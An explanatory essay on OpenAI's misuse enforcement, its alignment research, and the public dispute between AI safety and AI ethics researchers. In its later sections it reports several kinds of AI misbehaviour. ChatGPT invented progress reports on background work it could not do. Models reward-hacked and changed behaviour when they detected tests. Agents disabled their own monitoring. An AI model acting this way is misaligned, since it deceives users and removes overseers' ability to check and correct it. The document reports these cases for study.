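# OpenAI's trust and safety work, its alignment research, and the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

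## Misuse enforcement and alignment research at OpenAI, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its main products are the GPT series of language models and ChatGPT, the chatbot built on them. In June 2020 it started selling access to its models, and then needed staff to stop customers from abusing them. It also had researchers working on how to make models do what people intend, and others studying the technology's effects on society. These were different jobs, though outsiders tend to call them all "safety", and it is hard to establish from people's titles how much the groups worked together.

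OpenAI's division between misuse enforcement and alignment research is often confused with a public dispute outside the company, between researchers who worry mostly about AI escaping human control and researchers who work mostly on bias, labour conditions and accountability. That dispute doesn't match the division between OpenAI's teams, and someone who works on misuse enforcement may side with either camp or neither.

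### Three kinds of work

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules for the use of a product, detecting breaches and acting on them. The profession developed at online platforms. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Industry Overview* traces its growth from catching spammers and trolls to advising on a product's design before launch. Trust and safety staff look for misuse, which here means using the product for a purpose the provider forbids, so they look for a person responsible for the harm. They often find out quickly when they were wrong, because a customer complains about an unfair block or a banned spammer returns under another name. They get no such feedback from abuse that nobody detects.

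Alignment research studies whether an AI system tries to do what its designers or users intend. The suspected source of harm is the model itself, which can go wrong even with a well-meaning user because training taught it the wrong thing. Researchers can find out within weeks whether people prefer a new version of a model already on sale, but they may be unable to properly test the alignment of systems more capable than their human supervisors until such systems exist. OpenAI recognized early that it had to align both its current models and more capable future ones. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2022) that alignment was critical to the company's mission of building general-purpose AI, and the magazine observed that OpenAI already had an alignment problem with its only commercial product.

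Policy research covers a model's social effects, misuse risks and governance. Miles Brundage, who headed it at OpenAI, described the team in SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022) as a kind of internal think tank. It gathered evidence on how models might do harm, deliberately or by accident, including harm from users, biased training data and shifts in the labour market. That evidence informed product rules and talks with governments, which a separate public policy team handled. Feedback on such research is slow. In 2018 Brundage had co-written a report on malicious uses of AI that looked five to ten years ahead. In 2022 he pointed to criminals faking voices to commit bank fraud, much as he and his co-authors had imagined, and to language generation, which had advanced far faster than they expected.

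Brundage also called these fields "somewhat ill-defined and overlapping", and the early history of enforcement bears that out.

### From vetting customers to detecting misuse

In June 2020, OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. The model stays on those servers, so OpenAI can cut off access. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one reason for selling an API instead of publishing the model, because it could not withdraw an open release that turned out to have harmful uses.

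OpenAI's first controls applied more to customers than to text. It began with a private beta and chose who could join. Before an application could go live, its developer had to pass a production review, which covered how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-ended applications were a concern because a tool that turns any prompt into unlimited text is easy to abuse. Developers could lower the risk by keeping a human in the loop, filtering outputs or restricting topics. OpenAI also set token quotas, which cap how much text an application can process, and rate limits, which cap how fast it can send requests. It said it would terminate access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faked grassroots support), and for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

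Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run product safety. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that about 30 of the company's roughly 180 people worked on the applied side at the time. He said the terms of service prohibited certain uses, such as illegal surveillance, but the company had no content policy yet and its only content filter was very inaccurate.

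In spring 2021, that arrangement proved inadequate because knowing the customer was not enough to prevent misuse. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, Adler describes a prominent customer whose text-based role-playing game ran on OpenAI's model. The game's stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. The customer had early access and appeared in OpenAI's own marketing. Adler does not name it, but the description fits the Utah startup Latitude, which made *AI Dungeon*. According to WIRED's 2021 report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a new OpenAI monitoring system had revealed the problem.

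The episode is also hard to classify by the source of the harm. Adler writes that sometimes users started the sexual content, which was misuse, and sometimes the AI started it without being asked. The monitoring system could detect both, but the remedy might be a ban for misuse and retraining for unprompted content from the model.

In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waitlist, so any developer in a supported country could sign up (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI still required review before launch, but it now relied much more on detecting abuse afterward. The announcement also listed nine forbidden categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware.

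Dave Willner became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to Neowin, and held the post until July 2023. OpenAI had been enforcing against misuse for about twenty months when he was appointed. Willner had started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He rose to head of content policy at Facebook and later ran community policy at Airbnb, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*. He left Airbnb in 2021 and consulted for OpenAI before taking the job.

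### How enforcement works

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper by OpenAI staff (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is the fullest public account of the company's enforcement system. It describes how they built OpenAI's content classifier, a model that scores text for whether it falls under a forbidden category. The rule against hate is a good example of the process.

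The written rule forbade content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on identity. That was too vague to apply consistently, so the team broke it into grades. Threats and calls for violence against a group counted as severe, and derogatory stereotypes as less severe. Neutral mentions of a group were allowed, as was quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. Annotators then labeled real examples. Where they disagreed with OpenAI's auditors, the two sides discussed the hard cases in regular calibration sessions, and the team rewrote the instructions with more examples.

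Training the classifier was difficult because undesired content was scarce. When Markov and colleagues sampled customer traffic at random, only 3.4% of the samples fell into any undesired category. They therefore used the current classifier to choose what people should label next, picking texts that it scored as probably undesired or could not classify confidently. About 40% of these samples turned out to be undesired. An early version also labeled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because groups that are often targets of hate appear so often in hateful examples. The team added artificial sentences that directed the same insults at people and at objects such as blankets, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

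If abuse is rare in live traffic, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are abusive, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 950 abusive requests and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are right. A company that closed an account at every flag would act on more than ten innocent requests for each abusive one.

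This happens because the category is rare, and some real categories are rarer than the invented one. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts. At that rate, less than 4% of the imaginary classifier's flags would be correct.

Staff can raise the score at which a request is flagged. If that cut the catch rate to 80% and the false-flag rate to 0.1%, 44% of flags would be correct, but the filter would miss 200 abusive requests instead of 50. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that he had found gains of this sort by recalibrating the old filter's thresholds. No threshold removes the trade-off, so staff normally have to investigate a flag before treating it as proof of abuse.

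A human reviewer can see context that a score leaves out. "I will kill you" counts as violence under the taxonomy but may be a line from a thriller. In the *AI Dungeon* case, Futurism relayed a user's complaint that the new system had flagged a mention of an "8-year-old-laptop". Users also objected that manual review invaded their privacy, which is a real drawback.

It also helps to look at the whole account instead of a single request. With the first invented classifier, an innocent account that sends 100 requests will collect one false flag on average. If errors fall at random, only about one such account in 300 will collect five or more. An account with 30 abusive requests among its 100 will collect about 29, so counting flags per account separates the two far better than any one flag could. But errors don't always fall at random. A support group for black women would have set off that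 early classifier repeatedly, and its account would have looked like a persistent offender's, so somebody still has to read the messages.

Patterns also matter because the 2022 classifier did not cover everything OpenAI prohibited. It covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, but not political campaigning, spam, deception or malware. Spam in particular can consist of messages that are harmless individually and recognizable as spam by their volume.

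An API account usually belongs to a developer, and the abuser is usually one of the developer's users. After reviewing misuse, OpenAI could therefore press the developer to clean up, as it did with Latitude, or cut off the whole application. The last step was to revise the rule, and the limits of OpenAI's classifier helped shape the revision. After months of debate over the role-playing game, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses altogether, explaining in November 2021 that its system could not reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable content. In a later essay, Adler puts more weight on users' emotional attachment to chatbots, but also mentions the lack of tools.

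### Alignment research in the same years

The best inside description of OpenAI's alignment work is Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, published in August 2022 while Hilton worked there. Hilton estimated that the research staff, about half the organisation, consisted of roughly 100 people working on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The count excludes trust and safety staff, who were not researchers in this sense. OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer both reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added that many of its claims no longer held, and warned that the company's leadership tended to make misleading statements.

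Hilton distinguished two kinds of alignment team. One, practical alignment, tried to make the models OpenAI sold behave as well as possible. Its best-known product was InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further on human judgements of their answers, so that they followed instructions instead of just continuing a text. Customers much preferred these models, although OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) maintained that the original motive was progress on long-term alignment problems, not commerce.

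Researchers working on scalable alignment looked for methods that would still work when people can no longer judge a model's output directly. One project tested this on book summaries. A person who has not read a novel can't tell whether a summary of it is faithful, so the researchers had the model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, which gave people steps small enough to check. Another project trained models to write criticisms that help a human judge spot flaws. This research addressed the risk that a model would satisfy its supervisors because they could not see what was wrong with its work, rather than the risk that people would misuse it.

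According to Hilton, most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, stopped after a group of staff left around the end of 2020 to found the rival company Anthropic. The core alignment team was less affected. Four of its seven members were still at OpenAI in 2022, and none of the seven had gone to Anthropic.

### How separate the groups were

Misuse enforcement and alignment research were formally separate at OpenAI. Hilton listed Alignment, Policy Research, Applied Safety, and Trust and Safety as distinct teams, and judged all of them useful for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. However, author lists show some contact between the teams.

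Eight people wrote OpenAI's March 2022 post on misuse, which reported that abuse often differed from what the company had feared. They included Brundage from policy research, Adler from product safety, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research. Adler, Sandhini Agarwal and Tyna Eloundou also wrote the moderation paper that August with five others, and Markov and colleagues thank Brundage for feedback on it. The tie between policy research and enforcement looks solid, but the evidence of a tie between alignment research and enforcement is thinner. Leike helped write the post on misuse, but that doesn't establish whether the alignment team used enforcement data in its research.

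Misuse enforcement and alignment research also shared tools. OpenAI used its moderation classifiers to filter training data for later models, and Adler recalls the company building safe behaviour into the models themselves, which left developers with less filtering to do. Markov and colleagues suggested in one sentence of their paper that such classifiers might one day help make very capable systems reliable enough for high-stakes use, but the paper describes no joint project to pursue this.

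A 2023 podcast from the Integrity Institute, an association of trust and safety workers at technology companies, is weaker evidence than it first appears. It paired Willner with Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher and the moderation paper's first author. After the recording, the institute's director, Sahar Massachi, wrote in Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* that alignment is also integrity work because it deals in trade-offs and incentives, but this was an outsider's opinion. Markov's job, according to the episode page, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, was building content moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The podcast therefore paired the head of enforcement with the person who built the classifiers, and one would expect those two to work together at any company that enforces rules by machine.

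Hilton wrote that teams "work closely with one another" in a sentence about practical and scalable alignment that doesn't mention trust and safety. These sources also don't include the size of Willner's team or who read its incident reports. The posts and interviews don't show whether alignment researchers went through abuse cases every week in 2022 or hardly ever.

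## What alignment research can learn from enforcing rules on deployed models

OpenAI's alignment researchers may have had good reason to read abuse cases, even if they rarely read them. Enforcement staff saw what happened when large numbers of strangers used a language model, and some of what they saw contradicted the company's predictions. It is less clear how much that experience helps people who worry more about the model's behaviour than the customer's.

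### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it worried especially about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its first rules and detection tools for dangers that researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some sent spam promoting dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

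This doesn't show that influence operations were rare, because OpenAI gave no counts for each kind of misuse, and a competent propagandist probably tries harder to stay hidden than someone selling pills. But the company's advance list of threats left out abuse that turned up within two years.

As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. People running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI feared that a language model would do this work for them. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation with a small number of customers, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short texts might be the greater risk, because a propagandist can use them to amplify a misleading story or make it look popular.

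The pilot was good evidence that the cap did little, but much weaker evidence about propaganda, because it involved only a few customers working with OpenAI, and probably none of them were propagandists. The revised view about short texts was therefore still a prediction, though better informed than the earlier one.

OpenAI also found that academic benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, missed many of the risks it saw in practice. Some covered only one narrow issue, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. The benchmarks also often left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse.

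Markov and colleagues measured a similar gap when they built OpenAI's content classifier. They trained one version on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on the company's real traffic. Their score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abuse the classifier catches, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On self-harm, this version scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score only to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. For hate, the three scores were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843. Real prompts were usually much longer than the public examples, many of which came from sites like Wikipedia and Twitter. Public examples of self-harm were also hard to find, which probably explains part of the low first score.

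OpenAI at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and did not filter toxic text from its training data as aggressively as it might have for a product. It later addressed this weakness by reusing its enforcement classifiers to filter training data. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company still filtered with classifiers in 2025, but found that most of the effective safety work came after the first stage of training, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. Filtering can also introduce bias, since a classifier that wrongly marks mentions of black women as hateful would delete innocent text about them from the next model's training data.

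### Alignment research that improved the product

With InstructGPT, alignment research helped the product rather than the reverse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewarded the kind of answer that people had preferred when comparing answers.

Customers got a model that stuck to the task, was less likely to produce harmful or false text, and needed fewer examples in the prompt of the behaviour they wanted. OpenAI presented this as a case of safety and commercial value coinciding, but warned that they won't always. More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate and align, which would delay sales. A product that is useful to its user can also harm everyone else, as when marketers' automated copywriting fills the internet with junk.

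The research depended on the product too, because many of the training prompts came from people trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Most of these were ordinary requests, which the researchers could collect without a trust and safety team. InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment research benefits from having users, but it provides little evidence about whether catching abusers also helps.

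### Christiano's warning and Casper's reply

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people should not confuse alignment with a company's content rules. His earlier work on human feedback was one of the foundations of InstructGPT. He sees alignment as a purely technical problem. Whether a chatbot writes erotica or gives political opinions is, in his view, its designer's choice, so two companies could both solve alignment and choose differently.

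Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious products and then present these as alignment's great successes, though he did not accuse any company of choosing badly. In a passage that Stephen Casper quotes, he warned that frustrated users might come to associate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". They might then oppose the whole field, including research meant to prevent human extinction. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at around 10 to 20 percent, so the harm of losing public support for that research would outweigh the benefit of a polite chatbot.

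Casper, another AI safety researcher, called the response "a reply but not an objection". Casper accepted the warning but thought that people worried about existential risk should put much more emphasis on present uses of AI. Casper argued that harms from these uses matter even when they don't threaten anyone's survival, and that work on them produces tools and institutions that people can use again when the stakes are higher. For example, making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to detect unusual situations, and improving recommendation systems requires separating what people want from what they merely click on. Laws against discriminatory AI could create a bureaucracy that later slows the release of dangerous systems.

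Casper's last reason was political. Researchers who work on present harms should be allies, but some had told Casper that the existential-risk community dismissed their work. Casper called it "overwhelmingly clear" that this dismissal was a far bigger source of backlash than inoffensive chatbots. Casper's evidence was a number of conversations over a few months, which seems thin for such a confident claim.

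The two agree on more than their exchange might suggest. Christiano also wanted researchers to test alignment techniques on existing systems, and was especially interested in training models to be honest, which gets harder to check as models' knowledge surpasses ours. Content rules can be useful for such tests even if they are unrelated to the ultimate goal. A researcher can study whether a model reliably obeys a ban on erotica, and learn from any failures, without caring whether the ban is a good idea.

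Casper's examples, though, come from engineering and law. They don't establish that catching spammers in particular teaches anyone much about alignment.

### Which lessons carry over

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), Antonina Vykhrest makes a more direct case for borrowing from trust and safety. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, argues that AI companies risk repeating mistakes that online platforms took two decades to learn from. Her five lessons are to include experts on people and society in safety teams, design for safety from the start, disclose problems openly, prepare for unintended harm, and involve the communities that a product affects.

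Most of this is advice about running an organisation, and some of it fits alignment well. Platforms had no formal way to share intelligence on terrorist content until they set up a common database of digital fingerprints, years after the Islamic State began posting. An AI company that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour in its model could warn its competitors sooner than the platforms did. But Vykhrest concedes that alignment, interpretability and autonomous systems raise new technical problems, and platform experience helps less with those.

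One useful technical habit is to expect the other party to adapt. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier performed poorly on deliberate misspellings, such as "d3ath" for "death". A filter that does well on ordinary spelling may therefore fail against anyone trying to evade it. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with tests, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In both cases, a good score may mean only that the test was easy to recognise or avoid.

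Alignment researchers can also learn from trust and safety teams' experience with vague rules. OpenAI's staff had to turn "hate" into grades and examples before annotators could apply it consistently, and "do what the user intends" is no clearer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without specifying whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and provided no backup, and the user lost the data. Trust and safety teams face similar ambiguity, but a company can decide what its own rule means, whereas ChatGPT needed to ask what the user intended.

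Enforcement staff also have practice with unforeseen failures, including failures of their own tools. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. It had learned a shortcut that worked in training but not elsewhere, and alignment researchers fear the same kind of mistake in far more capable models. To find such shortcuts, Markov and colleagues deleted pieces of a text until the classifier's score dropped, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16 and showed what had triggered the flag. They judged about 97% of the triggers to be truly unsafe and reviewed the rest by hand. This method works when a person can see whether a few words are offensive, but I doubt it would work well on a model's plan for a week of work.

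The biggest difference is that the adversary in enforcement is a user, whereas in alignment research it can be the model itself. Closing an abusive user's account doesn't fix a flaw in the model, because every other account uses the same model.

Sheahan shows how the same monitoring can find both misuse by users and misbehavior by models. OpenAI used AI models to look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user wanted help rewriting an emotional plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user meant to deceive someone, Sheahan writes, OpenAI would treat this as human misuse and might act against the account. In another,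 ChatGPT said it would work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours. The user had done nothing wrong in that case, so OpenAI had to fix the model.

So detection methods carry over to alignment research better than remedies do. But the search starts from signs that a user is unhappy, so a model that deceived people and left them satisfied would be much harder to find.

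### Learning from failures after release

OpenAI applies the idea of learning from use more broadly through iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and using what it learns to make the next ones safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defends this practice on the grounds that AI will progress through a series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to practice by treating weak systems with great caution, which OpenAI gave as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

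Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 discussions and rejected this history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports his argument that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that nothing about this approach assumed a sudden jump. OpenAI made a partial release and followed it with a full one months later, which supports Brundage's first point.

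Brundage's more important objection was about the burden of proof. If OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people who want to delay a later model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listens. Brundage called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Caution can be sensible even if the feared harm never happens, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

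Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described a different problem to Nolan. Iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, he said, but a new OpenAI model may differ a lot from the last. OpenAI partly conceded this in its own post, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said it might restrict some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

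Learning from a failure also requires noticing it and surviving the damage. Spam meets both conditions fairly well. A company can miss thousands of spam messages, find the pattern later and close the accounts, and the harm is small. If a model's first serious failure disabled the people supervising it, they might be unable to build a better version.

OpenAI's researchers have tried to learn before a model's release some of what they would otherwise learn only afterward. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the count of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with what happened after release. In the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed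 by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The method also greatly underestimated the rate of one kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

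Very rare failures are even harder to find before release. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million replies. A test of 100,000 replies would miss it about 90% of the time, but a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce about a thousand cases on the first day. Monitoring after release would find the problem quickly, but relying on it is acceptable only if a thousand dangerous replies are tolerable.

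A limited release can reduce that drawback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, but the episode is better evidence for small, closely watched trials than for releasing a new model to the public.

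OpenAI's later disclosures make it harder to assume that someone will notice misbehavior in time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by mid-October 2026, most of which dated from May or June and came to light only months later. Monitoring did reveal these alignment failures, several of them in training or testing. But *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two further cases in which agents weakened the monitoring itself, which a spammer with an ordinary account can't do.

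## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics since 2023

Casper's evidence that the existential-risk community dismissed work on present harms came from private conversations, but within months people were arguing about it in public. "AI safety community" loosely refers to people who fear loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and "AI ethics community" to those who work on bias, labour and accountability, though many researchers care about both.

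### The public statements of 2023

The public quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of near-term dangers, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed within days.

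The letter opened with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and the first work it cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written that paper, criticised the letter on 31 March in a statement published through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru had founded after co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused the letter of ignoring existing harms, namely the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight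 to the far future. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone meant claiming their support only for the sentence containing the citation, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. This is a poor defence, because that sentence contains the phrase about human-competitive intelligence that Gebru and colleagues objected to. The institute's denial that it was unconcerned about present harms was more convincing, since it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour among them.

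The division between the camps was also less clear than the exchange made it look. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, argued that AI well short of human level could already worsen existential risks, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war. Many of the 37 signatories who were later interviewed said that existential risk was not their main concern.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe dangers, and that a short text might help. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks said that governments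 should address the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. So neither organisation denied that AI was already doing harm. Their critics objected to their priorities and to their association with several executives who warned of extinction while still building the technology.

### The case for each priority

People who put present harms first can point to victims. In Scientific American in 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Establishing that these harms happen requires no forecast. A police force can withdraw a faulty system, and a regulator can check afterwards whether arrests became more accurate. Many of the people harmed also have little influence over the technology. Gebru and colleagues wanted migrants, gig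 workers and artists to have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

People who put catastrophic risk first argue that trial and error doesn't work if the first error is final. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that humanity should accept from a technology that might destroy it. The median machine-learning researcher in one survey put the chance of an outcome such as extinction, if AI reached human-level intelligence, at 5 percent, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.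 Even if the researchers had exaggerated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times the limit.

The obvious objection is that the 5 percent is a guess about something that has never happened. Price replies that risk managers often have only rough expert judgement to go on, and that people who want to dismiss a risk this large need to be extremely sure they are right. Taken alone, that rule would require everyone to worry about any story that was horrible enough. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether those experts know what they are talking about, and many in the AI ethics community think they don't.

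Price's principle doesn't imply that present harms should get less money, and Price wants researchers to work on both. The most bitter part of the dispute is about whether they can do so in practice.

### Distraction as a causal claim

The distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need", according to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar case that June.

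This is a claim about cause and effect, and whether it is true is a separate question from whether the risk of extinction is real. Testing it would mean comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had not talked about extinction, which nobody can observe.

The claim also has several versions, and some may be true while others are false. Members of the public might worry less about bias after reading about extinction. Lawmakers might write rules for future systems and neglect existing ones. Foundations might move their grants. AI companies might hire people to study runaway AI instead of people who study discrimination. Public concern seems the least likely of these to decline, because a newspaper reader can easily worry about two things, whereas a legislature has limited time and a company has a limited payroll.

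### Public concern

The version about public concern also has the best evidence. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, registering their predictions in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact each would have.

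The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In Study 1, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 on a five-point scale.

In Study 2, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That is still some evidence of an effect, but Study 3, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found a change of +0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. The earlier result was probably a fluke, although Study 3 recruited only Americans, while half the participants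 in Study 2 were British.

The experiment measured people's opinions immediately after they read five headlines, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a year of news coverage. By 2024, even the control group had presumably heard plenty about both kinds of danger. Participants could also rate every danger a 9, whereas money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the data support little beyond that.

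A test by campaigners who want action on existential risk makes large-scale distraction of the public look even less likely. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried out messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children were the most effective overall. If talk of extinction barely moves the public, it can't easily crowd out their other worries. But it may still sway the much smaller number of people who write laws and award grants.

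### Policy and money

Critics still make the policy version of the argument. Kayser-Bril (2026) says in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that before 2023, policymakers in Washington and Brussels used "AI risks" to mean proven risks. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May statement's warning, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril thinks executives saw how useful the warnings were and took full advantage of them.

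AI companies had commercial reasons to want a weaker law whether or not anyone mentioned extinction, so the sequence is suggestive but not conclusive. Warning that a product might kill everyone is also an unlikely way to avoid regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues make both points in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They break the distraction argument into causal steps and, for each step, ask whether the supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that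 some trade-offs are real. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

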